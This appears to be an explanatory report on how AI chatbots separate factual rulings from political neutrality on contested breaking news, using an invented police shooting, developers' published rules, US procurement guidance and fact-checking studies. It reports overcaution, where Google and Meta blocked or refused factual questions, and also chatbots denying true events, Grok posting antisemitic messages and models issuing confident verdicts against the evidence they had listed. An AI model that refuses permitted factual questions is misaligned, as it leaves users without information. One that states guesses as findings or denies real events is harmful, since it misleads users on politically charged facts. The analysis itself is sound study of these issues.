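# Political neutrality training and factual rulings on contested breaking news

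## The two kinds of political question and the two rules for answering them

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People ask chatbots about politics, and most of the companies that build them use neutrality training, which means training and standing instructions meant to stop a model from taking sides on political questions. A user who asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up will usually get arguments for and against, or a polite refusal. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes safeguards of both kinds.

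The same user may then ask who was at fault in yesterday's shooting and get an answer with no hedging. That answer is a factual ruling, which is a model's statement that a disputed factual claim is true or false. The shooting is a contested breaking event, a recent event whose facts are still coming in and matter to opposing political sides. The chatbot seems to be cautious about the wrong question. It holds back on tax even though no discovery could prove it wrong there, but gives a firm answer about the shooting, which next week's news might contradict.

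Developers deliberately write one rule for questions of fact and another for questions of value. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them to answer factual questions from evidence and reliable sources. For most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it wants them to give relevant context and take no stance. There is a good reason not to apply the second rule to every question. As *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out, a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind about politics would have to hide the facts most likely to change it. So the rules can require an unhedged answer to a factual question. "Who was at fault?" is harder, because it mixes fact with judgement and people ask it before the facts are known.

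### An invented shooting

The following case is invented. During a protest outside a city hall, a police officer fires three shots into a car and kills the driver. Within an hour the police chief, who was not there, announces that the driver had steered at the officer. Two witnesses tell reporters that the car was turning away to leave. A bystander's eight-second phone video begins after the second shot. The officer wore a body camera, but the police have not released the recording. Politicians who support the protest call the shooting murder, and those who oppose the protest call it self-defence. By evening people are asking chatbots about it.

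Their questions form a ladder, with plain fact at the bottom and policy at the top. The table starts from the bottom.

| Question | What an answer rests on | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Did a shooting happen? | Accounts from the police, the hospital and people at the scene | Fact |
| Who fired? | Identification of the officer, bullet casings, the police's own admission | Fact |
| Was the car moving towards the officer? | Video, tyre marks, witnesses, and a choice of moment | Fact, with some interpretation |
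| Was the shooting justified? | All of the above, a legal standard, and somebody's judgement under it | Legal judgement, shading into value |
| Should the law change? | Evidence about effects, and a view of what matters more | Policy, resting on values |

The two ends fit a standard classification. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a paper on persuasion, sorts posts from an online debate forum into propositions of fact, value and policy. A proposition of fact concerns how the world is, and evidence could in principle resolve a disagreement about it. Whether the car was moving towards the officer is therefore a question of fact, even if no camera caught it and nobody ever finds out. A proposition of value judges something good or bad, right or wrong, and a proposition of policy concerns what people should do.

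Whether the car was moving towards the officer can depend on the moment. A car rolling forward with its wheels turned can be heading for the officer at the first shot and be past him by the third. Anyone answering has to specify the moment, because the officer may have had grounds for one shot and none for the next. The wording matters too, because "the driver drove at the officer" adds a claim about intention to the description of the car's path, and a video of the car cannot directly record intention.

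The word "justified" adds a legal question. Suppose that in this city an officer may shoot when he reasonably believes that someone's life is in danger. A prosecutor needs to know the car's path and speed, how far away the officer stood, what he could see and whether he had room to step aside. Then she has to decide whether a belief he formed in about a second was reasonable. People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about that, and their disagreement need not be about policy, since they may all support the law.

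Prosecutors and courts exist to settle such matters, and their decisions are themselves facts. If the prosecutor declines to charge the officer, a chatbot can say so plainly. But "justified" has a moral sense as well as a legal one, and someone may accept that the law allowed the shooting and still think it wrong. If the chatbot says only "yes, it was justified," the reader can't tell which sense it means. "Who was at fault?" is ambiguous in the same way.

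These middle questions are the hardest for a chatbot because neither of the developers' rules works well on them. Evidence on questions at the bottom of the ladder usually arrives fast, and both political sides accept most of it. At the top, the rule about opinions plainly applies. The path of the car has a true answer, so presenting "both perspectives" treats a factual question as a matter of opinion. But on the first evening there may be nobody outside the police with good enough evidence to give that answer, and a flat statement would then be a guess. The answer also matters politically, because many people who hear that the car was heading for the officer will conclude that he was entitled to shoot, even if the chatbot offers no opinion on that.

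The right answer also changes with time. If the police release the recording on the fourth day and it clearly shows the car turning away, the caution that was correct on the first evening would now be evasive. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy.

### Four kinds of dispute

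News reports describe very different disputes with the same few phrases, such as "officials and witnesses disagree" or "the parties disagree." These phrases can refer to four situations, and a good answer is different for each.

Partisans sometimes dispute what the evidence has already settled. For example, a rumour might claim that nobody died and the protesters staged the scene, even though the hospital, the family, the police and the medical examiner all confirm the death. Even if half the country believed the rumour, a chatbot that gave each side a paragraph would mislead its user. OpenAI asks its models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", but these two measures conflict when a rumour is widely believed and has no evidence behind it.

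On the first evening, however, the best evidence of the car's path is missing. The phone video starts too late, and the police have not released the recording. A careful answer gives the competing accounts, attributes each one, and names the evidence that would decide between them. Waiting is reasonable here because the recording's release could settle the question.

Waiting may not help when good evidence already exists but conflicts. Suppose the body camera seems to show the car still approaching, while a second video from a balcony seems to show it turning away. Somebody has to weigh the two, allowing for lens, angle and the timing of the shots. Conflicting accounts also aren't necessarily equally credible. The witnesses were at the scene and the police chief was not, which counts in their favour, but the chief may have watched the recording before he spoke, and the witnesses may have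 come to protest against his officers. An answer that only presents the two statements side by side omits these considerations.

Other disputes would remain even if the factual record were complete. Two people can agree on every frame of video and still disagree about whether police should ever fire at a moving car, because one gives more weight to the officer's safety and the other to the driver's life. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* says that a question has no single objective answer if it depends at any point on contested values. Read strictly, that includes whether a shooting was morally justified and whether the law should change. The path of the car is still a factual question, however angry people are about it.

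Fact-checkers and researchers who build automatic fact-checking systems have labels for disputes of fact. "Supported" and "refuted" are directional verdicts, while "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" are non-directional verdicts. A model's evidence threshold is how much evidence it requires before it gives a directional verdict. None of the labels fits a dispute about values, and a model that applies one to such a dispute presents an opinion as a finding.

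Mistakes in handling factual disputes are easier to miss. "There is no evidence that the car was turning away" sounds like a ruling against the witnesses. In the invented case it would be false, because their testimony is evidence. Even a corrected version, "no video shows the car turning away", would mislead a user who did not also learn that the police had not yet released their video.

### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

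A developer first trains a model on a large, fixed collection of text, then on feedback. With human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Brookings suggests recruiting raters with more varied politics because this could reduce partisan skew. Developers can also have a second model rate the answers using written criteria, which is usually called AI feedback.

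Training can reward political reticence. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which rewards a model for answers that come closer to a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This kind of training shifts a model's tendencies but gives it no checklist for sorting questions. Whether a model treats "who was at fault?" as a matter of fact or of opinion may therefore depend on which training examples the question resembles.

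Developers add a second layer with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers can rewrite this prompt without retraining the model. It influences political answers, although Anthropic warns that the method is not foolproof. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the text for a model offered in September 2026, advises caution about personal opinions on contested politics and gives separate directions for recent events.

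Anthropic applies the two rules to a single episode in another of its system prompts. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls. If a user asks, Claude is to confirm the suspension and describe the export controls fairly, without giving a personal opinion on them. This case is easy because Anthropic knew firsthand what had happened and wrote the facts into the prompt, which left the model with a settled fact and a policy question, and nothing in between.

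For a real breaking event, the developer has usually supplied no such notice, so the answer depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. Anthropic gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 and tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without a search. If the invented shooting took place in September, a chatbot following that instruction with web search switched off would give no ruling, even on whether anyone had fired a gun.

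When search is switched on, the chatbot can use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually from the web, and the model reads them before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) presents web search as the remedy for a fixed training set but warns that Claude can still make mistakes. An answer about last night's shooting depends heavily on what reporters and officials had published by the time of the search. If most of the pages the model reads repeat the police chief's statement, those pages are effectively one source. Answers may not improve even after better information is published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models about false online claims that it had already written about.

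The instructions that govern this step are harder to inspect. Anthropic explains on its *System prompts* page that it publishes one version for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that the published text omits other instructions, including guidelines on web search and citation. His evidence for their contents is Claude's own description of them.

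A grader is a model or person that scores another model's answers against written criteria, either to give feedback during training or to test a finished model. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade answers for even-handedness, which means giving matching requests from opposing political sides help of equal depth and quality. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score badly. A grader can detect this by comparing the two answers. To grade an answer about the path of the car, it would also need to know what evidence was available when the chatbot replied and how far that evidence settled the question.

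## What developers train models to do with political questions

Anthropic and OpenAI have published long descriptions of how their models should handle politics, and both leave much of sorting fact from opinion to judgement. Google, Meta and xAI (maker of the chatbot Grok) have given shorter instructions or blocked some questions. Since July 2025 the US government has also had a rule for the models it buys.

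### Rewarding a trait

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models on character traits written in the first person. One is to avoid "strong partisan stances" on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Another is to discuss abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".

Developers train the model with reinforcement learning. A scorer rates each practice answer by how closely it fits the desired trait, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. If the question is whether cities should ban handguns, an answer that gives the cases for and against a ban scores much higher than one that argues only for it. After enough rounds, the model gives both cases without being told to.

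The effect of a trait such as the one against sounding identifiably conservative or liberal depends heavily on how the scorer interprets it. Suppose the police in the invented shooting have released their recording, and it clearly shows the car turning away from the officer. "The car was turning away" is then the accurate answer, and also the one the protest's supporters hoped for. A scorer that checks only whether an answer sounds partisan might rate a vaguer answer higher, but a scorer that has information about the recording should not. Anthropic does not specify in its account of the training what information the scorer receives.

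The system prompt adds explicit instructions to these trained habits. In November 2025 Anthropic said its latest prompt for Claude included six political behaviours. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions but keep to "factual accuracy and comprehensiveness when asked about any topic". It should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test.

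Companies that build their own products on a developer's model can change these defaults. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists balanced treatment of controversial topics among the behaviours that such a company may switch off, for example in an app for debate practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly allows a developer to set up, for example, a chatbot that opposes affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the person using such a chatbot may not know about the setting. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI does not allow outside customisation to introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming an informed opinion.

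### Correcting a user who is wrong

One of Anthropic's traits for Claude could affect how it handles a factual mistake. Under this trait, Claude is meant to "present objective data without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset" on topics that might involve biases, and to inform rather than "challenge existing beliefs".

Suppose that after the recording comes out, a user asks, "Now that the video proves he drove straight at the officer, why are people still protesting?" The question has a loaded premise, a disputed or false assumption built into it. Claude could begin by telling the user that the recording shows the opposite. It could describe the recording accurately later in its answer, without saying that this contradicts the question. Or it could list the protesters' grievances without addressing the premise.

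The trait does not support the last answer, which withholds the relevant data, but it seems to favour only describing the recording over telling the user that he is wrong. A defender of the trait could reply that "mindset" means a person's outlook, so Claude should leave the user's politics alone and still correct his facts. That is a sensible reading of "mindset", but "existing beliefs" is broader and would include a belief about which way a car was going. Taken literally, then, the trait could discourage an explicit correction, which a user who reads quickly may need.

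Other parts of Anthropic's rules, however, favor correcting a false premise. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to "point out things people might not want to hear" and to avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. An answer that explained the protest but let the premise stand would break that rule. Anthropic adds that respecting a user's independence does not stop Claude from saying that some things are false. The constitution is newer than the earliest traits, which Anthropic describes as experimental and regularly revises. In its post on the traits, Anthropic reports no separate test of this one, so its effect on corrections is an open question.

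OpenAI addresses the problem more directly in its guidance on sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them. It says that on objective questions, the factual parts of an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". A user who assumes that the car was heading for the officer should therefore get the same description of the recording as one who assumes it was not. The models may explain that a theory has no factual support, but they should not issue blanket condemnations or try to persuade the user.

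OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025, and an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The two adjectives cover different situations. The claim that the driver aimed at the officer is unsupported by any public video on the first evening after the shooting, and is shown to be false only when the recording comes out. A model that called the claim false on the first evening would be ruling too early.

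### Who decides that consensus is lacking

In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Because this includes empirical consensus, a factual question can get the same treatment as a question about tax policy when there is no consensus on the facts. The phrase does not specify whose agreement counts.

If the standard means agreement among the public, then the rumour that protesters staged the shooting would count as a perspective once enough people believed it. If it means agreement among experts, it works well for vaccines, which scientists have studied for decades, but badly on the evening of a shooting, when the closest thing to experts is investigators who have barely started.

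Treating consensus as a stand-in for the state of the evidence best fits the rest of the constitution. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches the strength of the evidence, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Under that rule, the police chief's announcement would count as evidence about the car's path but wouldn't settle it.

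A good argument for this independence is that officials sometimes have a stake in the dispute, as the chief does when he speaks for his own department. But if he has watched the unreleased recording, a model that discounts his statement is discounting the best-informed person who has spoken so far. The constitution leaves that judgment to Claude, and careful people could disagree about it.

OpenAI similarly says its models should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality" on questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". Its example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, is an easy case. In a political dispute, it is harder to decide whether the opposing view is "valid".

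OpenAI's models should usually take no stance on moral questions, but the company has decided that they should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Whether a model should take a stance therefore depends partly on what OpenAI considers beyond reasonable dispute, and not only on whether the question is about values or facts.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for keeping that category small. OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own account, and it cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom. This is a stronger argument for reticence about values than about facts, because withholding a fact, such as which way the car was going, doesn't make anyone freer.

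OpenAI's Model Spec also describes refusing to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda", because a refusal favours whatever account already prevails. In its example about Tiananmen Square, a model violates the Spec if it refuses to answer or if it gives a pleasant description of the square that leaves out the 1989 massacre.

Several people and systems decide whether a question is open. Company staff write the rules and examples, scorers apply them during training, and the finished model applies what it has learned to questions that none of those people have seen. If a shooting happened last night, the rules and training predate it. Unless the company has quickly added an instruction, the model responds without anyone at the company having judged whether the facts are settled.

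### Events a few hours old

OpenAI lists "rapidly changing circumstances" among the reasons for a model to express uncertainty. It wants its models to be more explicit about doubt when they are less sure or when a wrong answer would do more harm. They should usually express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "if my sources are correct", and give percentages only when asked. They should also look things up, and in one of OpenAI's examples the correct response is to search for Paraguay's current population rather than recite an old census figure.

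The Model Spec ranks the possible results of an answer, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking affects the evidence threshold but does not determine it, because the threshold also depends on how much better or worse each result is than the others. In an invented example, a confident right answer scores 10, a hedged right answer 7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −5 and a confident wrong answer −20. If *p* is the probability that the model's best guess is correct, answering confidently has an expected score of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), and hedging has an expected score of 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*). Answering confidently therefore scores higher than hedging only when *p* is above about 83%, and hedging scores higher than not answering when *p* is above about 42%.

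If a confident wrong answer loses 8 points instead of 20, the ranking stays the same, but a confident answer now scores better on average once *p* passes 50%. Two developers could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking, and one's chatbot would rule on the car's path hours or days before the other's, because they differ on how much worse it is to be confidently wrong than to be wrong with a caveat. For a political shooting, there is a case for a large penalty, since people act on early accounts and may never see the correction.

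Anthropic bases a similar position on honesty. Claude should not convey a belief "with more or less confidence than it actually has", so it should neither present a guess as a finding nor hedge on something well established. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so its choices about how to answer work more like policies than individual remarks. A chatbot that habitually guesses makes the same kind of mistake at every breaking event, whereas a reporter who guesses wrong about the car misleads one outlet's readers.

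How Claude should weigh search results matters most for recent news, but the public rules on this may be incomplete. The constitution mentions guidance on weighing "search results with differing levels of reliability" as an example of the more specific guidelines Anthropic may write, and says Anthropic may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them broadly. An outsider therefore cannot assume that the constitution explains how much weight Claude gives a police statement that two witnesses contradict.

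xAI has put instructions about current events into Grok's public system prompt. The version for Grok 4, from July 2025, directed the model to search for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Another line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line from the prompt for Grok's account on X, its social network, after the account posted antisemitic messages that month. The condition about substantiation is a rule about evidence, but it applied to claims of one political flavour. A neutral version would ask for the same substantiation whether a claim was politically incorrect or politically orthodox.

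Google blocked questions instead. In December 2023 it announced limits on the election questions that its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer, and during 2024 the chatbot sent many such questions to ordinary web search. This kept it from giving voters a wrong date or an invented quotation. Because the block worked by subject, Google did not have to separate fact from opinion or judge whether a consensus existed, but the block caught factual questions about candidates along with requests for opinions.

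After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, Meta programmed its assistant not to answer questions about the attack. Joel Kaplan, a Meta policy executive, said that chatbots are unreliable on breaking news and that Meta had preferred no answer to a wrong one. Some users got answers anyway, including a few that denied the shooting had happened. Critics saw the refusals as political suppression. Meta later moved away from refusals, and in its suggested system prompt for Llama 4, released in April 2025, it instructed the model not to refuse political prompts.

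OpenAI ranks giving no answer above a wrong answer and below a hedged right one, so such a block is reasonable only while the chatbot is more likely to mislead than to inform. That may well be true within an hour of a shooting. By the next day, a chatbot with web search should be able to say at least who was hurt and which facts officials have confirmed.

### The US government's two principles

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. The order argues that ideological biases built into models can make their output less accurate, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. This is a strong example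 because the race and sex of these figures are a matter of record, and the model got them wrong to serve a social aim.

That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) restated the order's two principles in guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

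The principles are compatible, and the first is unusually well suited to breaking news. Under it, a model should acknowledge the gap in the evidence on the evening of the shooting, then state a plain finding once the recording settles the matter, whichever side that helps. The neutrality principle covers less than its name suggests, because the word "intentionally" excludes any slant that nobody planned, such as one a model picks up from its training text or the pages it retrieves.

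Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. OMB told them to add the requirements to new contracts for language models, and to existing ones where feasible. It gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and set up a way for staff to report violations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems and does not cover the regulation of private AI use.

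At a minimum, a vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a document summarizing the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. A vendor could supply all of these without explaining how its model treats developing news. An agency may ask for more but does not have to. It could request material such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests and the system-prompt instructions for cases where reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". The question about the car's path fits that description well.

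Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the guidance as in force since March 11, 2026. The guidance will expire on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) included the requirements in its own procurement instructions.

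The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, has proposed a standard contract clause for AI systems. Its March 2026 draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems must not favour, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft let the government assess a system and suspend its use, and a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles could have to pay for the system's removal. After industry objected, GSA published a revision on June 17 that capped that cost and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal a month later, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*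 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

These rules cover federal purchases, but they can also affect the models the public uses, since companies may not want to maintain separate models that handle politics differently for agencies and for the public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all had to deal with the new requirements at a time when complaints of bias had become a business risk.

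Supporters of the order can argue that a government is entitled to buy accurate tools, and that asking for disclosure is a mild way to get them. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. A vendor that designs its own test can pass it and still sell a slanted model. Naming DEI as the example also gives companies that want to keep their contracts more reason to look for slant towards the left than towards the right.

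The government may also be a party to the dispute. Suppose the officer outside the city hall had been a federal agent, and the agent's department used a chatbot that told staff the recording contradicted the department's account. Truth-seeking would protect that answer, but an employee could still report it as partisan, and the department embarrassed by the answer would be the first to judge the complaint.

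## How a model arrives at a verdict on a breaking event

In the invented shooting example, a user asks a chatbot that evening whether the car was heading for the officer. The software first decides whether to search the web. If it searches, it fetches pages, and the model reads some of them, weighs them, reaches a verdict and writes it out. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the same confident, wrong answer, so a reader can't tell from the answer which step failed.

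### Deciding whether to search

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, about the capture, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the "confusion" to causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture. Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got it right.

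Wired called the denials "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed the decision about when to search. That inference is sound, though one repeat can't show what changed the decision. The model had no record of the capture because of its cutoff, and it didn't search for one before denying the event.

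Searching every time would be slow and expensive, so companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search. They do not disclose how the routing works, and users can't see how it has flagged their questions. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had therefore used less computing power on it.

A model that answers without searching should say that it cannot confirm or deny an event after its training cutoff, as Anthropic instructs Claude to do. Training data that end in September 2024 contain no report of a capture in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so the lack of a report is not evidence either way. Old information is still a good guide when little has changed, so a model that treats the lack of a report as a refutation will tend to make its mistakes on surprising events.

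Perplexity also told the user that the question's premise lacked support in "credible reporting or official records". Developers want models to correct false premises, but here the user's premise was true. The Tow Center worries that such answers could persuade people that they have been manipulated. It also calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described the situation "as of late 2025". That is too generous, because the date applied to the statement that Maduro was still president, not to the denial of an invasion.

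A model has no memory of a shooting a few hours old, but its memory is a better source for older subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted only 1.2%, and was not enough to settle the other 30.5%.

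### Counting reports that share a source

A search usually finds more text than the model will read. In the system that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), each search returned up to 40 passages, and the judging model read at most eight.

Odds show how much it matters if several of those passages come from one source. The claim here is that the car was moving towards the officer at the first shot. A news report favours that claim 3 to 1 if the report is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. A reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and then finds three such reports.

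If three reporters found this out independently, the reader multiplies the odds by 3 for each report:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if all three sites copied one wire story, only the first report counts, because the copies would have appeared whether the story was right or wrong. The odds are then 3 to 1, or 75%.

Under the invented scores used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's ranking of answers, a flat statement scores better than a hedged one only when the model is more than about 83% confident. A model that mistook the copies for independent reports would therefore be overconfident and state the claim flatly when it should have hedged.

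Many reports fall between these extremes. A reporter might repeat the police statement but also speak to a shopkeeper who saw part of the incident. If the second and third reports each multiply the odds by 1.5, the odds come to 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

The mistake can also change which side the evidence favours. Suppose the two witnesses who saw the car turning away are independent, and each one's testimony favours their account over the police account by 2 to 1. Together they divide the odds on the police account by 4. If the wire story is counted once, those odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. If it is counted three times, they are 27 to 4, or 87%. The witnesses' accounts also count for less if they talked to each other before they talked to reporters.

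Language models don't normally do this calculation, and a model may count three pages with the same quotation as three sources. The calculation also needs judgements that people can dispute, such as how far to trust a police chief's account of his own officer. Someone who initially gives the police account a 25% chance of being true would reach 50% after one wire story, not 75%. Search results can also lean towards one political side even if every page is accurate.

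### Choosing among four verdicts

Researchers often test fact-checking models on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Its annotators labeled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". On the first evening, the claim about the car's path would probably get "not enough evidence". If the body camera and the balcony video later seemed to contradict each other, the claim would get "conflicting evidence".

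*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models use the two non-directional labels, "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", when the evidence calls for them. The test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, which labels 150 of them conflicting, 35 not enough evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. Xu gave the models the annotators' own evidence, so no model could miss one side through a bad search. The models could choose any of the four labels, a set of permitted verdicts that Xu calls a contract. The instructions defined each label, told the models not to reduce a conflicting case to "refuted", and included three worked examples in which the right answer was always "conflicting".

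Despite that encouragement, the models often picked a side. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, voting by majority, gave directional verdicts on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models judging alone did so more often:

| Model | Directional verdicts on conflicting claims |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
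| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

When Xu shortened the instructions to the four labels with a few words on each, these four models' rates rose to 59–64%. Neither set of figures measures how often a chatbot picks a side in ordinary conversation, where it isn't given a list of labels.

One claim was that "chain migration" lets an immigrant to the United States bring in dozens of relatives. The evidence refuted this as a claim about direct sponsorship, since nobody can petition for an aunt, uncle or cousin. But it supported the claim for indirect sponsorship, because a naturalised citizen can petition for a parent, who can later petition for siblings. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.91, which would please one political side and leaves out the evidence that helps the other.

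The panel of models also picked a side on 6 of the 35 claims with not enough evidence, close to its rate on claims with conflicting evidence. More searching might turn up missing evidence, such as a newly released recording, but it will not by itself resolve a conflict between two videos that the model has already taken into account.

On a second test set, the four newer models gave directional verdicts on 24% to 38% of conflicting claims. Xu built that set by joining sentences from before and after edits to Wikipedia pages, so some of the "conflicts" may be updates, which are common in breaking news. If a hospital reports one death at noon and two at six, the later figure replaces the earlier one, and a model that answers "two" has made no mistake.

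### Seeing the conflict and ruling anyway

To test whether the models had picked a side because they overlooked the conflict, Xu asked each of the four newer models, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained both material support and material refutation. A model had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had wrongly picked a side (29 of 44 for Terra and 28 of 45 for Sonnet). On claims they had correctly judged supported or refuted, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet 11.6%.

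The other two models failed a check Xu had set in advance, because they missed the conflict too often in claims they had themselves labelled conflicting. The test therefore could not show what they recognised.

Asking a model directly about conflict prompts it to look for conflict, so a "yes" does not prove that the model had detected it while choosing a verdict. A second experiment comes closer to proving this. Xu had the models list the evidence for each side, then gave them their own lists before they ruled. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33 and had listed evidence against its verdict for 23.

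Xu tried several ways to stop the panel from overruling mixed evidence. All of them reduced the error but made the panel worse at judging claims that really were supported or refuted.

| Method | Directional verdicts on conflicting claims | Accuracy on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any member says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Rule only at 0.90 average confidence or above | 10.7% | 65% |
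| A separate model checks for mixed evidence and can veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Both the veto and the 0.90 threshold | 6.0% | 56% |

Majority voting has the same weakness as counting copied news stories, because the votes of models that share a tendency are not independent. Of the 27 panel errors with all three votes on record, 14 were unanimous. In the other 13, two models outvoted a third that had chosen a non-directional verdict.

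The confidence threshold worked poorly because the panel's average confidence was nearly as high when it wrongly overruled a conflict (0.90) as when it gave a correct directional verdict (0.93).

Having the models list the evidence first reduced the error for three of the four newer models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, much of the gain came from using the "conflicting" label more often. It made 17 fewer wrong directional verdicts but wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. A chatbot that did the same would be more cautious about the shooting on the first evening, but it might also describe the facts as disputed after the recording had settled them.

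All these error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which are uncertain. Xu started an independent check but did not finish it. Two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims using the same written rules and agreed on 10. One labelled three claims as conflicting and the other labelled two, but none of these were the same claim.

The evidence refutes the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" for healthy people, but is qualified for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. AVeriTeC labels this conflicting. Many careful readers would answer "refuted" and mention the exception, so some of the verdicts that Xu counts as errors may be reasonable. A verdict that contradicts the model's own list of evidence is harder to defend, though a model can list opposing evidence and still have good grounds to discount it.

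### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess confidently partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. A student has the same reason to answer every question on a multiple-choice exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

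"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

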